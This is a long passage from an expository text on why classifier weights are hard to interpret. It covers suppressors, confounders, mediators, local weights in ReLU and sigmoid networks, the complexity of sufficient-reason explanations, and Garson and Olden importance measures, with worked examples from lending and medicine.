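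The same argument applies to checks for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test measures ability exactly, except that it gives members of one group five extra points, and that ability is equally distributed in both groups. A classifier that subtracts five points from that group's results recovers ability exactly, so the two groups have the same average score. An auditor who removes the weight of −5 on group membership will raise that group's average five points above the other's, creating the kind of disparity the audit was meant to prevent.

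Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about. They accept that some people only want to know what the model computes. For example, a developer removing unused features needs to know which weights are zero, and a suppressor's weight correctly shows that the model uses that feature.

### Symptoms, mediators and missing features

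Even a feature that is strongly associated with a class may not be one of its causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a diabetes test for which the patient was supposed to skip breakfast but did not. The blood glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, in grams, and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$):

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

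The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. From these numbers one can work out the best classifier, which is a single-layer network:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{diabetes})}{P(\text{no diabetes})} \approx 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C - 43.7 .$$

Neither feature causes diabetes, so the weights don't measure causal effects, even though the classifier is as accurate as these two features allow. High glucose is a symptom of diabetes, and lowering it for a day would change the classifier's answer without curing anyone. Breakfast is a suppressor. Its weight is negative because a larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose reading, not because eating protects against the disease. With a reading of 130, a patient who ate 30 grams of carbohydrate has a 97% probability of diabetes, and a patient who ate 60 grams has a 21% probability.

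A true cause can also have a weight of zero. Suppose fertiliser $x$ makes plants taller and taller plants yield more grain:

$$m = 3x + \text{noise}, \qquad y = 2m .$$

A model that predicts the yield $y$ from fertiliser alone gives fertiliser a weight of 6, the true effect of an extra unit on the yield. If height $m$ is also a feature, the model gives height a weight of 2 and fertiliser a weight of 0, since fertiliser adds nothing to the prediction once the height is known. Height is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect. Both models are correct, but a farmer who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that fertiliser doesn't affect the yield.

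Omitting a feature can distort the other features' weights as much as including one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

| | Vaccinated | Flu cases | Not vaccinated | Flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
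| Younger people | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In each age group, vaccination halves the risk of flu. But most vaccinated people are old, and old people get flu more often, so vaccinated people have a higher rate of flu overall. A classifier with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of about +0.4 towards flu. Adding age as a feature changes the weight to about −0.8. Age is a *confounder* because it affects both who gets vaccinated and who gets flu.

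The weights of the classifier without age still describe its behaviour correctly, and it would predict flu better than guesswork. But it can mislead someone who acts on it. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and others in 2015, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association was real because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have delayed the care that lowered the asthma patients' risk. Credit scoring has a milder version of the problem. Borrowers can raise their score by getting a higher credit limit and spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

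These examples are part of Lipton's broader argument that linear models are not strictly easier to interpret than deep networks. He separates three meanings of transparency. The first is that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which is impossible for a linear model with many thousands of features. The second is that every part of the model has an intuitive meaning, which is not the case when the inputs are complicated combinations of the original measurements. Linear models often need such inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. The third is that the training method is understood. Lipton gives linear models the advantage here because one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, although for softmax networks this holds only with a penalty on large weights.

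### When learned weights measure causes

Psychologists have asked a closely related question about how people and animals learn what leads to what. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that a learner attaches a strength $V$ to each cue, such as a light or a tone, and expects an outcome in proportion to the summed strengths of the cues present. After each trial, the strengths of those cues change in proportion to the error:

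$$\Delta V_i = \eta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_{k\ \text{present}} V_k\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. This update rule is also a standard way to train a single-layer network with one output and no sigmoid, so the strengths are the network's weights.

Suppose someone eats three kinds of meal equally often. Hives follow 10% of meals with neither prawns nor peanuts, 60% of meals with prawns alone, and 60% of meals with both. The strengths settle, apart from small fluctuations, where the average error is zero for each kind of meal. The background, which is present at every meal, ends at 0.1 and prawns end at 0.5. Peanuts end at 0, even though hives follow 60% of meals with peanuts and only 35% of meals without them. Each strength is a *conditional contrast*, the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without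 the cue, while the other cues stay the same.

Patricia Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, showed that the strengths settle at such contrasts when the combinations of cues are nested, as they are here, meaning each larger combination contains all the cues of the smaller ones. The result also requires the learning rate to be the same whether or not the outcome occurs. David Danks (2003), in *Equilibria of the Rescorla–Wagner Model*, derived the long-run strengths for a much wider range of experiments and found that they agree with theories based on probabilities more often than psychologists had thought. When cues appear in every combination and their effects do not add up, no set of strengths can match all the contrasts. For exclusive-or with all four combinations equally common, for example, the strength settles at 0.5 for the background and 0 for both switches.

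A conditional contrast measures a cause only if the cue is a possible cause of the outcome, not a symptom of it, and the outcome's other causes are equally common in cases with and without the cue. If the person took an antihistamine whenever peanuts were on the plate, the contrast of 0 could hide a real allergy.

Even then, Cheng argued, the contrast understates a cause's strength when the outcome often happens anyway. Prawns can only make a difference in the 90% of meals that would not have led to hives without them. If the causes act independently, the chance that prawns produce hives in one of those meals is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the background rate had been 90%, the same chance would have given prawns a weight of only about 0.06.

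### Different meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these questions by asking what it means for a feature to have no importance. It could mean that the model's output never changes with the feature, that the feature is independent of the outcome, that it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, or that changing it would not change the outcome. The features in the examples so far meet different combinations of these definitions.

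| Feature | Weight | Associated with the outcome by itself? | Adds information to the other features? | Would altering it alter the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat channel | Large | No | Yes | No |
| Fertiliser, when height is also a feature | Zero | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blood glucose as a sign of diabetes | Large | Yes | Yes | No |
| One switch in exclusive-or | Zero | No | Yes | Yes |

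The weight does not reliably predict any of the other three columns. It matches the column on added information in the first three rows but not in the exclusive-or row, because a single-layer network cannot represent the interaction.

Raskutti and colleagues add a fifth meaning, that removing the feature would not increase the lowest error the model can achieve. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on the type of model. Removing one of the exclusive-or switches doesn't make a single-layer network any less accurate, but it reduces the accuracy of a network with a hidden layer from perfect to chance.

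In the last row, if the second switch is on half the time at random, their causal definition gives the first switch no causal importance, although flipping it always reverses the answer. This is because the definition compares only the overall distribution of outcomes under different settings of a feature, and the answer is "yes" half the time whichever way someone sets the first switch.

The paper also proves when some of the meanings coincide. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect in the paper's sense. If the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold, then a feature affects that function exactly when it adds information that the other features don't provide. This second result doesn't hold when features are redundant. When a lender's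 records contain each applicant's income twice, weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 10 and −9.2 all produce the same scores, so the weight on either copy can be almost anything.

Definitions of fairness differ in the same way, according to Raskutti and colleagues. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. *Individual fairness*, as they read it, requires that changing the attribute alone does not change the prediction. The hiring classifier with a weight of −5 on group membership satisfies demographic parity, as long as ability follows the same distribution in both groups, but violates individual fairness. Setting the weight to zero makes it satisfy individual fairness but violate demographic parity. An auditor who looks only at weights is therefore testing for individual fairness, whether or not they intend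 to.

### Recent attempts to correct for suppressors and shifting data

Activation patterns apply to linear classifiers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends them to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then uses training examples near that input to convert the linear model's weights, called *local weights*, into an activation pattern.

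Their small example has two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Near a given input, the local weights are proportional to $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$, so the suppressor $x_3$ usually gets a non-zero weight. The covariance of $x_3$ with the local score is proportional to $s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2) = 0$, so its entry in the pattern is zero.

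This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it applies to a wide neighbourhood. In a very small round neighbourhood, the three features barely correlate, and the pattern becomes proportional to the local weights again. The method therefore depends on choosing a suitable width.

On artificial images with known correct answers, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate against correlated background noise, it did about as well as or worse than simple edge detectors, which do not use the classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the correct answers for a separate set of images. Users with real data do not have such answers, so they will probably get worse results.

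Martin and Haufe use knowledge of causes instead. They start from the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all the sets of other features that might already be known. In the breakfast example there are two such sets. If nothing else is known, learning what breakfast contained does not change the probability of diabetes. If the glucose reading of 130 is known, the probability is 18%, and learning that breakfast contained 30 grams of carbohydrate raises it to 97%. The average of the two changes is about 0.40, so a light breakfast seems to be strong evidence of diabetes.

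Their modified version, cc-Shapley, calculates how much knowing about breakfast would help predict diabetes if someone had *set* the glucose value by an outside intervention. The value would then no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would not help, and its credit falls to zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and the method credits that gain to glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets no credit if the causal diagram contains no path through which it could be associated with the outcome.

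In a simulated example where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the risk, and cc-Shapley corrected the direction. On real measurements of eight proteins, the two methods differed less. cc-Shapley needs a correct causal diagram, which researchers rarely have, and the number of feature sets to consider doubles with each added feature. It also does not single out causes, since it still gives credit to glucose as a sign of diabetes.

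Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, try to separate causal from misleading features in a trained model without a causal diagram. They need data from at least three environments, such as hospitals, one of which is the reference. For each feature, they replace its values in every other environment with values drawn from the reference and measure how much the model's output changes on average. Their score, the normalised sensitivity ratio, is the variance of these average changes across environments divided by their squared mean. A score of zero means that the average change is the same in every environment compared with the reference, which they take to mean that the feature is causal.

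In a linear model, each of these changes equals the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between its old and new values. Doubling the weight turns changes of 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 4 and 6, so the ratio stays the same. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as a strength, because the test can detect a misleading feature even if its weight is small. But for a linear model, the score therefore depends only on how the feature's values differ between environments, as long as the weight is not zero.

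The test separates causal features from misleading ones only by assuming that misleading features shift between environments while causal ones keep the same distribution. If patients are older at one hospital than at another and age is a cause of the outcome, the test will flag age as misleading. The test also fails when all the other environments have shifted equally far from the reference.

When simulated data met the assumptions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, the test separated the two kinds of feature perfectly. Results on real data were much weaker. For bicycle rentals, Vlontzos and colleagues classed eight of twelve features as causal from background knowledge. On average, 75% of the seven features that the best versions ranked highest were causal, compared with 67% for seven features picked at random. On wine quality, the best result was 57%, compared with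 55% for random picks. The rental data also do not fit the assumption well, because average temperature, one of the eight features classed as causal, differs by 6 to 9 °C between the environments.

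## Why a hidden layer leaves no fixed weight from feature to class

A hidden layer adds a second set of weights between the features and the classes, and applies a nonlinear activation function to the values that pass through it. Without that function, multiplying the two sets of weights together would give one fixed weight from each feature to each class. The nonlinearity can make a feature's effect on a class score vary from one input to another.

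### A hidden layer with no activation function

Suppose each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. If $W_1$ is the matrix of weights from features to hidden units and $W_2$ is the matrix of weights from hidden units to classes, the scores are

$$s = b + W_2(a + W_1x) = (b + W_2a) + (W_2W_1)\,x .$$

This is the formula of a single-layer network whose weights are $W_2W_1$. The weight from feature $i$ to class $c$ is the sum, over all hidden units, of the weight into the unit times the weight out of it, $\sum_j u_{cj}v_{ji}$.

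We can rebuild the lender's three-class network in this form, with hidden unit 1 computing income minus missed payments and hidden unit 2 computing income plus missed payments.

| Class | Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Resulting weight on income | Resulting weight on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Refer | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

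An extra £10,000 of income raises every applicant's approval score by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, even though no connection joins income directly to "approve". Step 4 of the argument, that no weight joins a feature to a class, is true of this network, but it only means that we have to multiply to find a feature's effect.

Grosse points out in *CSC321 Lecture 5* that a single linear layer can replace any sequence of linear layers, however long. An exercise in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, is to prove that extra linear layers never let a network represent more, and to give an example where they let it represent less. The lender's network would be such an example if it had only one hidden unit, because the two weights would then have to be in the same proportion for every class. In the table, they are 0.8 to −1.0 for approval but −0.2 to 0.1 for referral.

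The product $W_2W_1$ is also more informative than either layer alone. Doubling a hidden unit's bias and all the weights into it, and halving the weights out of it, leaves every score the same, so the size of a single weight in either layer is arbitrary. This is also true of ReLU units, because doubling a ReLU unit's total doubles its output.

### The local weight

To see what an activation function changes, raise feature $i$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The total of hidden unit $j$ changes by $v_{ji}\delta$. The unit's output changes by that amount times the slope of the activation function at the unit's current total, $z_j$. The class score then changes by $u_{cj}$ times the change in the output. Adding up the hidden units and dividing by $\delta$ gives

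$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j u_{cj}\,f'(z_j)\,v_{ji}, \qquad z_j = a_j + \sum_k v_{jk}\,x_k .$$

This is the feature's *local weight*, the rate at which the class score changes with the feature at one particular input. It differs from the linear case only by the slope $f'(z_j)$, but $z_j$ depends on every feature that feeds the unit, so changing any of them can change the local weight. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of product for any number of layers.

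How the slope varies depends on the activation function. A ReLU has a slope of 0 when its total is negative and 1 when it is positive, so each unit either adds nothing to the sum or counts in full. The local weights of a ReLU network therefore stay constant as long as the same units are on, so they can be read exactly for each region of inputs. The slopes of sigmoid and tanh change smoothly, peaking at 0.25 and 1 respectively when the total is zero and falling towards 0 on either side.

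For example, a single sigmoid unit might receive income, in units of £10,000, with a weight of 4 and a bias of −12, and feed into the approval score with a weight of 2.

| Income | Unit's total | Slope | Local weight of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| £30,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| £40,000 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| £50,000 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

An extra pound of income changes the score about fourteen times as much at £30,000 as at £40,000. The effect of income here depends only on income, so a graph of the score against income can show it, though a single number cannot. A graph like this could also show Levey's example of body temperature, where both too low and too high are bad. When the effect of one feature depends on another, one graph per feature is not enough.

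### Exclusive-or at all four inputs

The smallest case of this is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two switches is on. Jurafsky and Martin give a network that computes it with two ReLU hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

(Their network also passes $y$ through a ReLU, which changes nothing at these inputs.)

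| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Effect on $y$ of raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The local-weight formula gives the same two numbers for values in between. While $x_1+x_2$ is between 0 and 1, only the first hidden unit is on, and the local weight of $x_1$ is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Above 1, the second unit is also on and adds −2 × 1 × 1 = −2, so the local weight is −1.

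A constant weight for $x_1$ would have to be +1 when the second switch is off and −1 when it is on. Both values follow from the four correct answers alone, so they are the same for anything that computes exclusive-or, even a lookup table, and training the network differently would not change them. Multiplying the two layers as if there were no activation function gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct only when the second switch is on.

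Even the local weight can mislead here, because it describes the effect of small changes and flipping a switch is a large one. At three of the four inputs, one hidden unit's total is exactly 0, where a ReLU has a corner and no defined slope. Software usually sets the slope there to 0. With the first switch off and the second on, the local weight of $x_1$ is then +1, but turning on the first switch lowers $y$ by 1. With both switches off, the local weight is 0, but turning on the first switch raises $y$ by 1.

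The network gets exclusive-or right by giving the two "yes" inputs the same hidden values, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. From the hidden layer on, it is a single-layer network with fixed weights of 1 and −2. Jurafsky and Martin describe any classifier with one hidden layer as logistic regression on features that the network has developed itself. Those features are easy to describe in this small network, where $h_1$ counts the switches that are on and $h_2$ is 1 only when both are, but hidden units in a trained network may have no such description.

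### A single-layer network trained on the same cases

A single-layer network cannot classify all four cases correctly. If it answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive, the four cases require

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0 .$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, so the conditions cannot all hold. Jurafsky and Martin credit the original proof to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969).

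Training still produces weights. The textbook notes *deep feedforward networks* report that minimising the squared error gives two weights of 0 and a bias of ½. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same values, and logistic regression also ends with zero weights and a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Of the two cases in which the first switch is on, one pushes its weight up and the other pushes it down equally, so they cancel. Someone reading these weights would conclude that neither switch matters, although the two together completely determine the answer.

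The zeros depend on all four cases being equally common. Suppose the case with both switches on is half as common as each of the others. The squared-error solution then has two weights of 0.2 and a bias of 0.4, so the model outputs 0.4 with both switches off, 0.6 with one on and 0.8 with both on, although the correct answer with both on is "no". If the training data never include that case, both weights become 1 and the bias 0, and the model fits its data perfectly. The rule behind the data is the same each time, but someone reading the weights could conclude that a switch has no effect, a weak positive effect or a strong one.

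Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) found the same trade-off in medical data. They trained networks with zero, three and five hidden units to distinguish cases of a disease from controls, using two strong predictors. Three hidden units did not fully separate the groups, and five may have been the best number, though with a risk of overfitting. Duh and colleagues expected such networks to be useful for recognising patterns in epidemiology, but a poor choice when researchers want to know the distinct effect of each predictor.

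### What is impossible

A network with a hidden layer may have no constant weight that gives a feature's effect on a class score at every input. This is true only if the local weight varies between inputs. If every ReLU unit is on for all the inputs the network ever receives, the network is linear over those inputs, and $W_2W_1$ gives its weights exactly.

A feature's effect on a class's score can vary in size but always have the same direction. Because the slopes of the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU are never negative, raising a feature can never lower a class's score if the products $u_{cj}v_{ji}$ for that feature and class are all positive. In the income example, the only product is 2 × 4 = 8, so raising income never lowers the score. In the exclusive-or network, the products for each switch are 1 and −2, so the sign of the local weight depends on which hidden units are on.

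For any one input, the local weights are exact and take little computation to find, since training relies on the same kind of calculation. Finding the effect of a particular edit takes even less, because it only requires changing the feature and running the network again. Levey calls this sensitivity analysis and lists it among the existing attempts at explanation. Step 6 of the argument therefore goes too far in ruling out any reading at all.

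But an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan may be asking about many inputs at once, such as which facts in the application were enough to cause the refusal. This is easy to work out from the weights of a single-layer network. With hidden layers, the weights still determine the answer, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation.

### The cost of answering questions about a decision

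In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalized and proved the folk belief that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it for the first kind takes fundamentally less computation. Their models have yes-or-no features and two classes. The *perceptron* has a single layer and answers "yes" when its score is at least 0. The other kind has hidden layers of ReLU units.

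For example, a bank might use a small perceptron with a bias of −2 to decide on loans. The applicant in the table scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the bank approves the loan.

| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Support for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Owns a home | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Long credit history | 1 | No | −1 |
| Recent default | −4 | No | 4 |

The last column shows how far the score would fall if the feature flipped. This is the weight if the feature is present and minus the weight if it is absent.

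*Minimum change required* is the question of whether flipping at most $k$ features can reverse the decision. For a perceptron, we can check this by flipping the $k$ features with the most support, leaving out any with negative support. Here one flip is enough, because a recent default would lower the score to −1.

*Minimum sufficient reason* is the problem of deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. We can again use the ranking to find the answer. Having no recent default is not enough by itself, since an applicant with nothing else in their favour scores −2. Adding employment raises the lowest possible score to 1, so these two facts are a smallest sufficient reason.

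*Check sufficient reason* is the problem of deciding whether a given set of features provides such a guarantee. For a perceptron, one can check this by setting every other feature to its least favourable value and seeing whether the score stays at 0 or above.

In *count completions*, we fix some features and count the ways of filling in the rest that lead to approval. For example, the bank approves five of the eight possible applicants who are employed.

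| Question | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial time* means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a list of features that reverses the decision when flipped. *coNP* contains those for which every "no" answer has one, such as an applicant who fits the supposed reason but is refused. A problem in $\Sigma_2^p$ can involve one search inside another, here through sets of features and, for each set, through the ways of filling in the remaining features. *#P* contains problems of counting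 solutions. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any of the complete problems in the table, but nobody has proved it.

Counting completions is the one question that is hard even for a perceptron. Listing eight applicants is easy, but fifty free features allow about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a ranking of the weights doesn't show how many combinations reach the threshold. Still, Barceló and colleagues show that the exact count is feasible for a perceptron whose weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for any perceptron. Under standard assumptions, neither is feasible for networks with hidden layers.

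The other questions become hard because ReLU units can act as logic gates. The unit $h_2$ in the exclusive-or network, for example, computes "both are on". One hidden layer can represent any list of conditions such as "A or B or C" and "C or D or not A". The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B - C)$ outputs 1 if the first condition fails and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - C - D)$ does the same for the second. If the score is minus the sum of all such units, the network outputs "yes" only when every condition holds. Deciding whether any input produces a "yes" is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete when conditions can have three or more terms, as these do.

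Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow networks with deep ones. Their hardness results already hold for networks with a small fixed number of layers, so the classes in the table do not distinguish depths. To compare depths, they use a finer classification and limit the precision of the weights. Under a further unproved assumption, they show that the minimum change required problem is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

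These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be far easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues say their definition is not meant to settle what interpretability is, since most definitions refer to human understanding. They also say the comparison depends on which questions one picks. A perceptron with a million features counts as interpretable by this standard, despite Lipton's objection that no person could work through it.

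Levey's patent offers a practical way around one of the hard problems. Its second measure of contribution uses known values that guarantee a decision, which are a sufficient reason. To test for this guarantee, the method calculates the highest and lowest value each hidden unit could take, and uses those to calculate bounds on the output. This is fast, but it treats the hidden units as if each could reach its extreme independently of the others. In the exclusive-or network with the second switch on and the first unknown, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The calculated range for $y$ is therefore −1 to 2, although $y$ is 1 when the first switch is off and 0 when it is on. Because the calculated range can be too wide, the method can miss a real guarantee, though it never reports a false one.

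### Later results

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the proof of Barceló and colleagues from yes-or-no features to continuous inputs, and finding the smallest sufficient reason remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

Hidden units alone don't prevent a complete description of how each feature affects the output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) starts from *neural additive models*, in which each feature passes through its own small network and the outputs are added. These models have hidden units but no interactions, so one graph per feature describes them completely. Earlier work had shown that the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model grows only in proportion to the number of features. A verification query asks whether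 a property of a network holds for a whole set of inputs. Each query can be hard to answer, though modern solvers handle many of them.

The method works for almost the same reason as ranking weights in a perceptron. Since the features do not interact, one can calculate separately how much each could lower the score if its value were unknown. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the largest possible losses from all the other features add up to less than the current margin, so it is best to fix the features with the largest possible losses.

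Refaeli and colleagues then let small groups of features share a network. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, even if the size of the groups has a fixed limit. The losses from each group can no longer simply be added together, because one unknown feature may appear in two groups, and the value that most lowers one group's output may raise the other's.

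They recover a workable method when the groups overlap little, or by demanding a stronger guarantee that must hold even if a shared feature takes a different worst-case value in each group. Explanations that meet this stronger guarantee are safe but can be larger than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, the methods gave smaller explanations than the usual approach of deleting features one at a time, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

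The perceptron's advantage is less clear for some questions about a model's behaviour as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that, for linear models, choosing a set of features that is sufficient for every input is harder than choosing one for a single input, while for neural networks the opposite holds. A perceptron with weights of 10 and 1 and a bias of −5 suggests why the linear case is harder across all inputs. Its possible scores are −5, −4, 5 and 6, so the second feature changes the score but never the decision. With many features, finding out whether a small weight ever changes the decision means searching for a combination of the other features that puts the score just below the threshold.

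Other questions about the whole model remain easy to answer for perceptrons. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every input in a class must meet, such as a rule that only men get loans. We can test a perceptron for this rule by setting the applicant's sex to female and every other feature to its most favourable value. If the score is still too low, no woman can get a loan. Calautti and colleagues prove that checking such conditions takes very little memory for perceptrons and is coNP-complete for networks with hidden layers. Checking that a condition is also the most informative one is harder still for these networks, but no harder for perceptrons.

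Some guarantees about a whole network can be computed efficiently if they cover only a fixed set of recorded inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) looks for features that, when fixed, preserve a prediction with at least a chosen probability. For a single input, fixing another feature can lower this probability. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" unless two equally likely switches are both on, and the input has only the first switch on. With nothing fixed, the probability of "yes" is 75%. Fixing the first switch lowers it to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. But averaged over all inputs, fixing another feature never lowers the probability that the prediction stays the same. One can therefore remove features one by one until removing any other would take the average below the chosen probability. This takes polynomial time even for a neural network, while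 the corresponding task for a single input is NP-hard. The guarantee for the whole network applies only to the recorded data, so it may fail for new kinds of input.

The result closest to reading weights comes from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. They look for a list of at most $k$ non-zero weights that describes a model around one input. The weighted sum must equal the model's output at that input exactly. For example, a borrower's interest rate of 8% splits into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history. A list is good if other inputs with the same weighted sum get nearly the same output from the model. Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best list for a neural network is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard, a level of difficulty that combines a search with a counting problem at every step.

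They get round this by minimising an easier quantity, the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output on random inputs near the chosen one. The error that matters is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times this gap, where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the random inputs closer. With five weights, the factor is 32 if the inputs come from the whole space ($\sigma = 0$) and about 1.3 if $\sigma = 3$, so the guarantee is most useful when the random inputs stay close to the chosen one. On small and medium-sized problems, an exact solver found the best list for the sampled inputs within seconds. On large problems, a faster approximate method found lists of nearly the same quality.

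## Methods that trace weights through the hidden layer

In a network with a hidden layer, no single weight connects a feature to a class, but the feature still affects the class through paths whose weights can be inspected. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to condense these paths into one number per feature without interpreting the hidden units. Others have written out the network's local weights in full, or designed networks with hidden layers that remain interpretable in some way.

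### Garson's shares and Olden's connection weights

Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, gives each feature a share of the importance, and the shares add up to 1. For each hidden unit, it divides the absolute value of each incoming weight by the total for that unit. A unit with weights of 3 and −1 therefore assigns three quarters to the first feature and one quarter to the second. The algorithm then averages these shares over the hidden units, with each unit counting in proportion to the size of its weight to the class:

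$$G_i=\frac{\sum_j |u_{cj}|\,r_{ji}}{\sum_j |u_{cj}|},\qquad r_{ji}=\frac{|v_{ji}|}{\sum_k |v_{jk}|}.$$

This version appears in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, which models the processing of plant waste. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, uses another version that multiplies the numerator and denominator of each hidden unit's fraction by the outgoing weight. The weight cancels, so every hidden unit counts equally.

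The two versions can give very different results. Suppose one hidden unit has weights of 3 on income and 1 on debt, and another has 1 on income and 3 on debt. If their outgoing weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the first version gives income 30% and debt 70%, while the second version gives them 50% each. A reader who sees only "Garson's algorithm" in a paper can't tell which version the paper used.

The *connection weight* approach, usually named after the ecologist Julian Olden, keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights along each path from a feature to a class and adds up the products:

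$$O_{ci}=\sum_j u_{cj}\,v_{ji}.$$

This is the matrix product $W_2W_1$ again, which is exact for a network with no activation function, such as the lender's linear network. For that network, Garson's algorithm gives income and missed payments 50% each for every class, because all the weights into the two hidden units have the same absolute value. These percentages don't show the direction of the effects, or that income matters twice as much per unit as missed payments for referral.

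Connection weights are no longer exact when the hidden layer has an activation function. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that they ignore every bias and activation function. This is equivalent to setting every hidden unit's slope to 1 in the local weight. In the earlier example with one sigmoid unit, income gets a connection weight of 8, although its local weight never exceeds 2. A ReLU unit whose bias is so negative that it always outputs 0 still counts in full. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) raises this objection for deeper networks, but it applies equally to one hidden layer.

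Keeping the signs can also make an important feature disappear. Levey's example of body temperature needs a score that falls in both directions, such as

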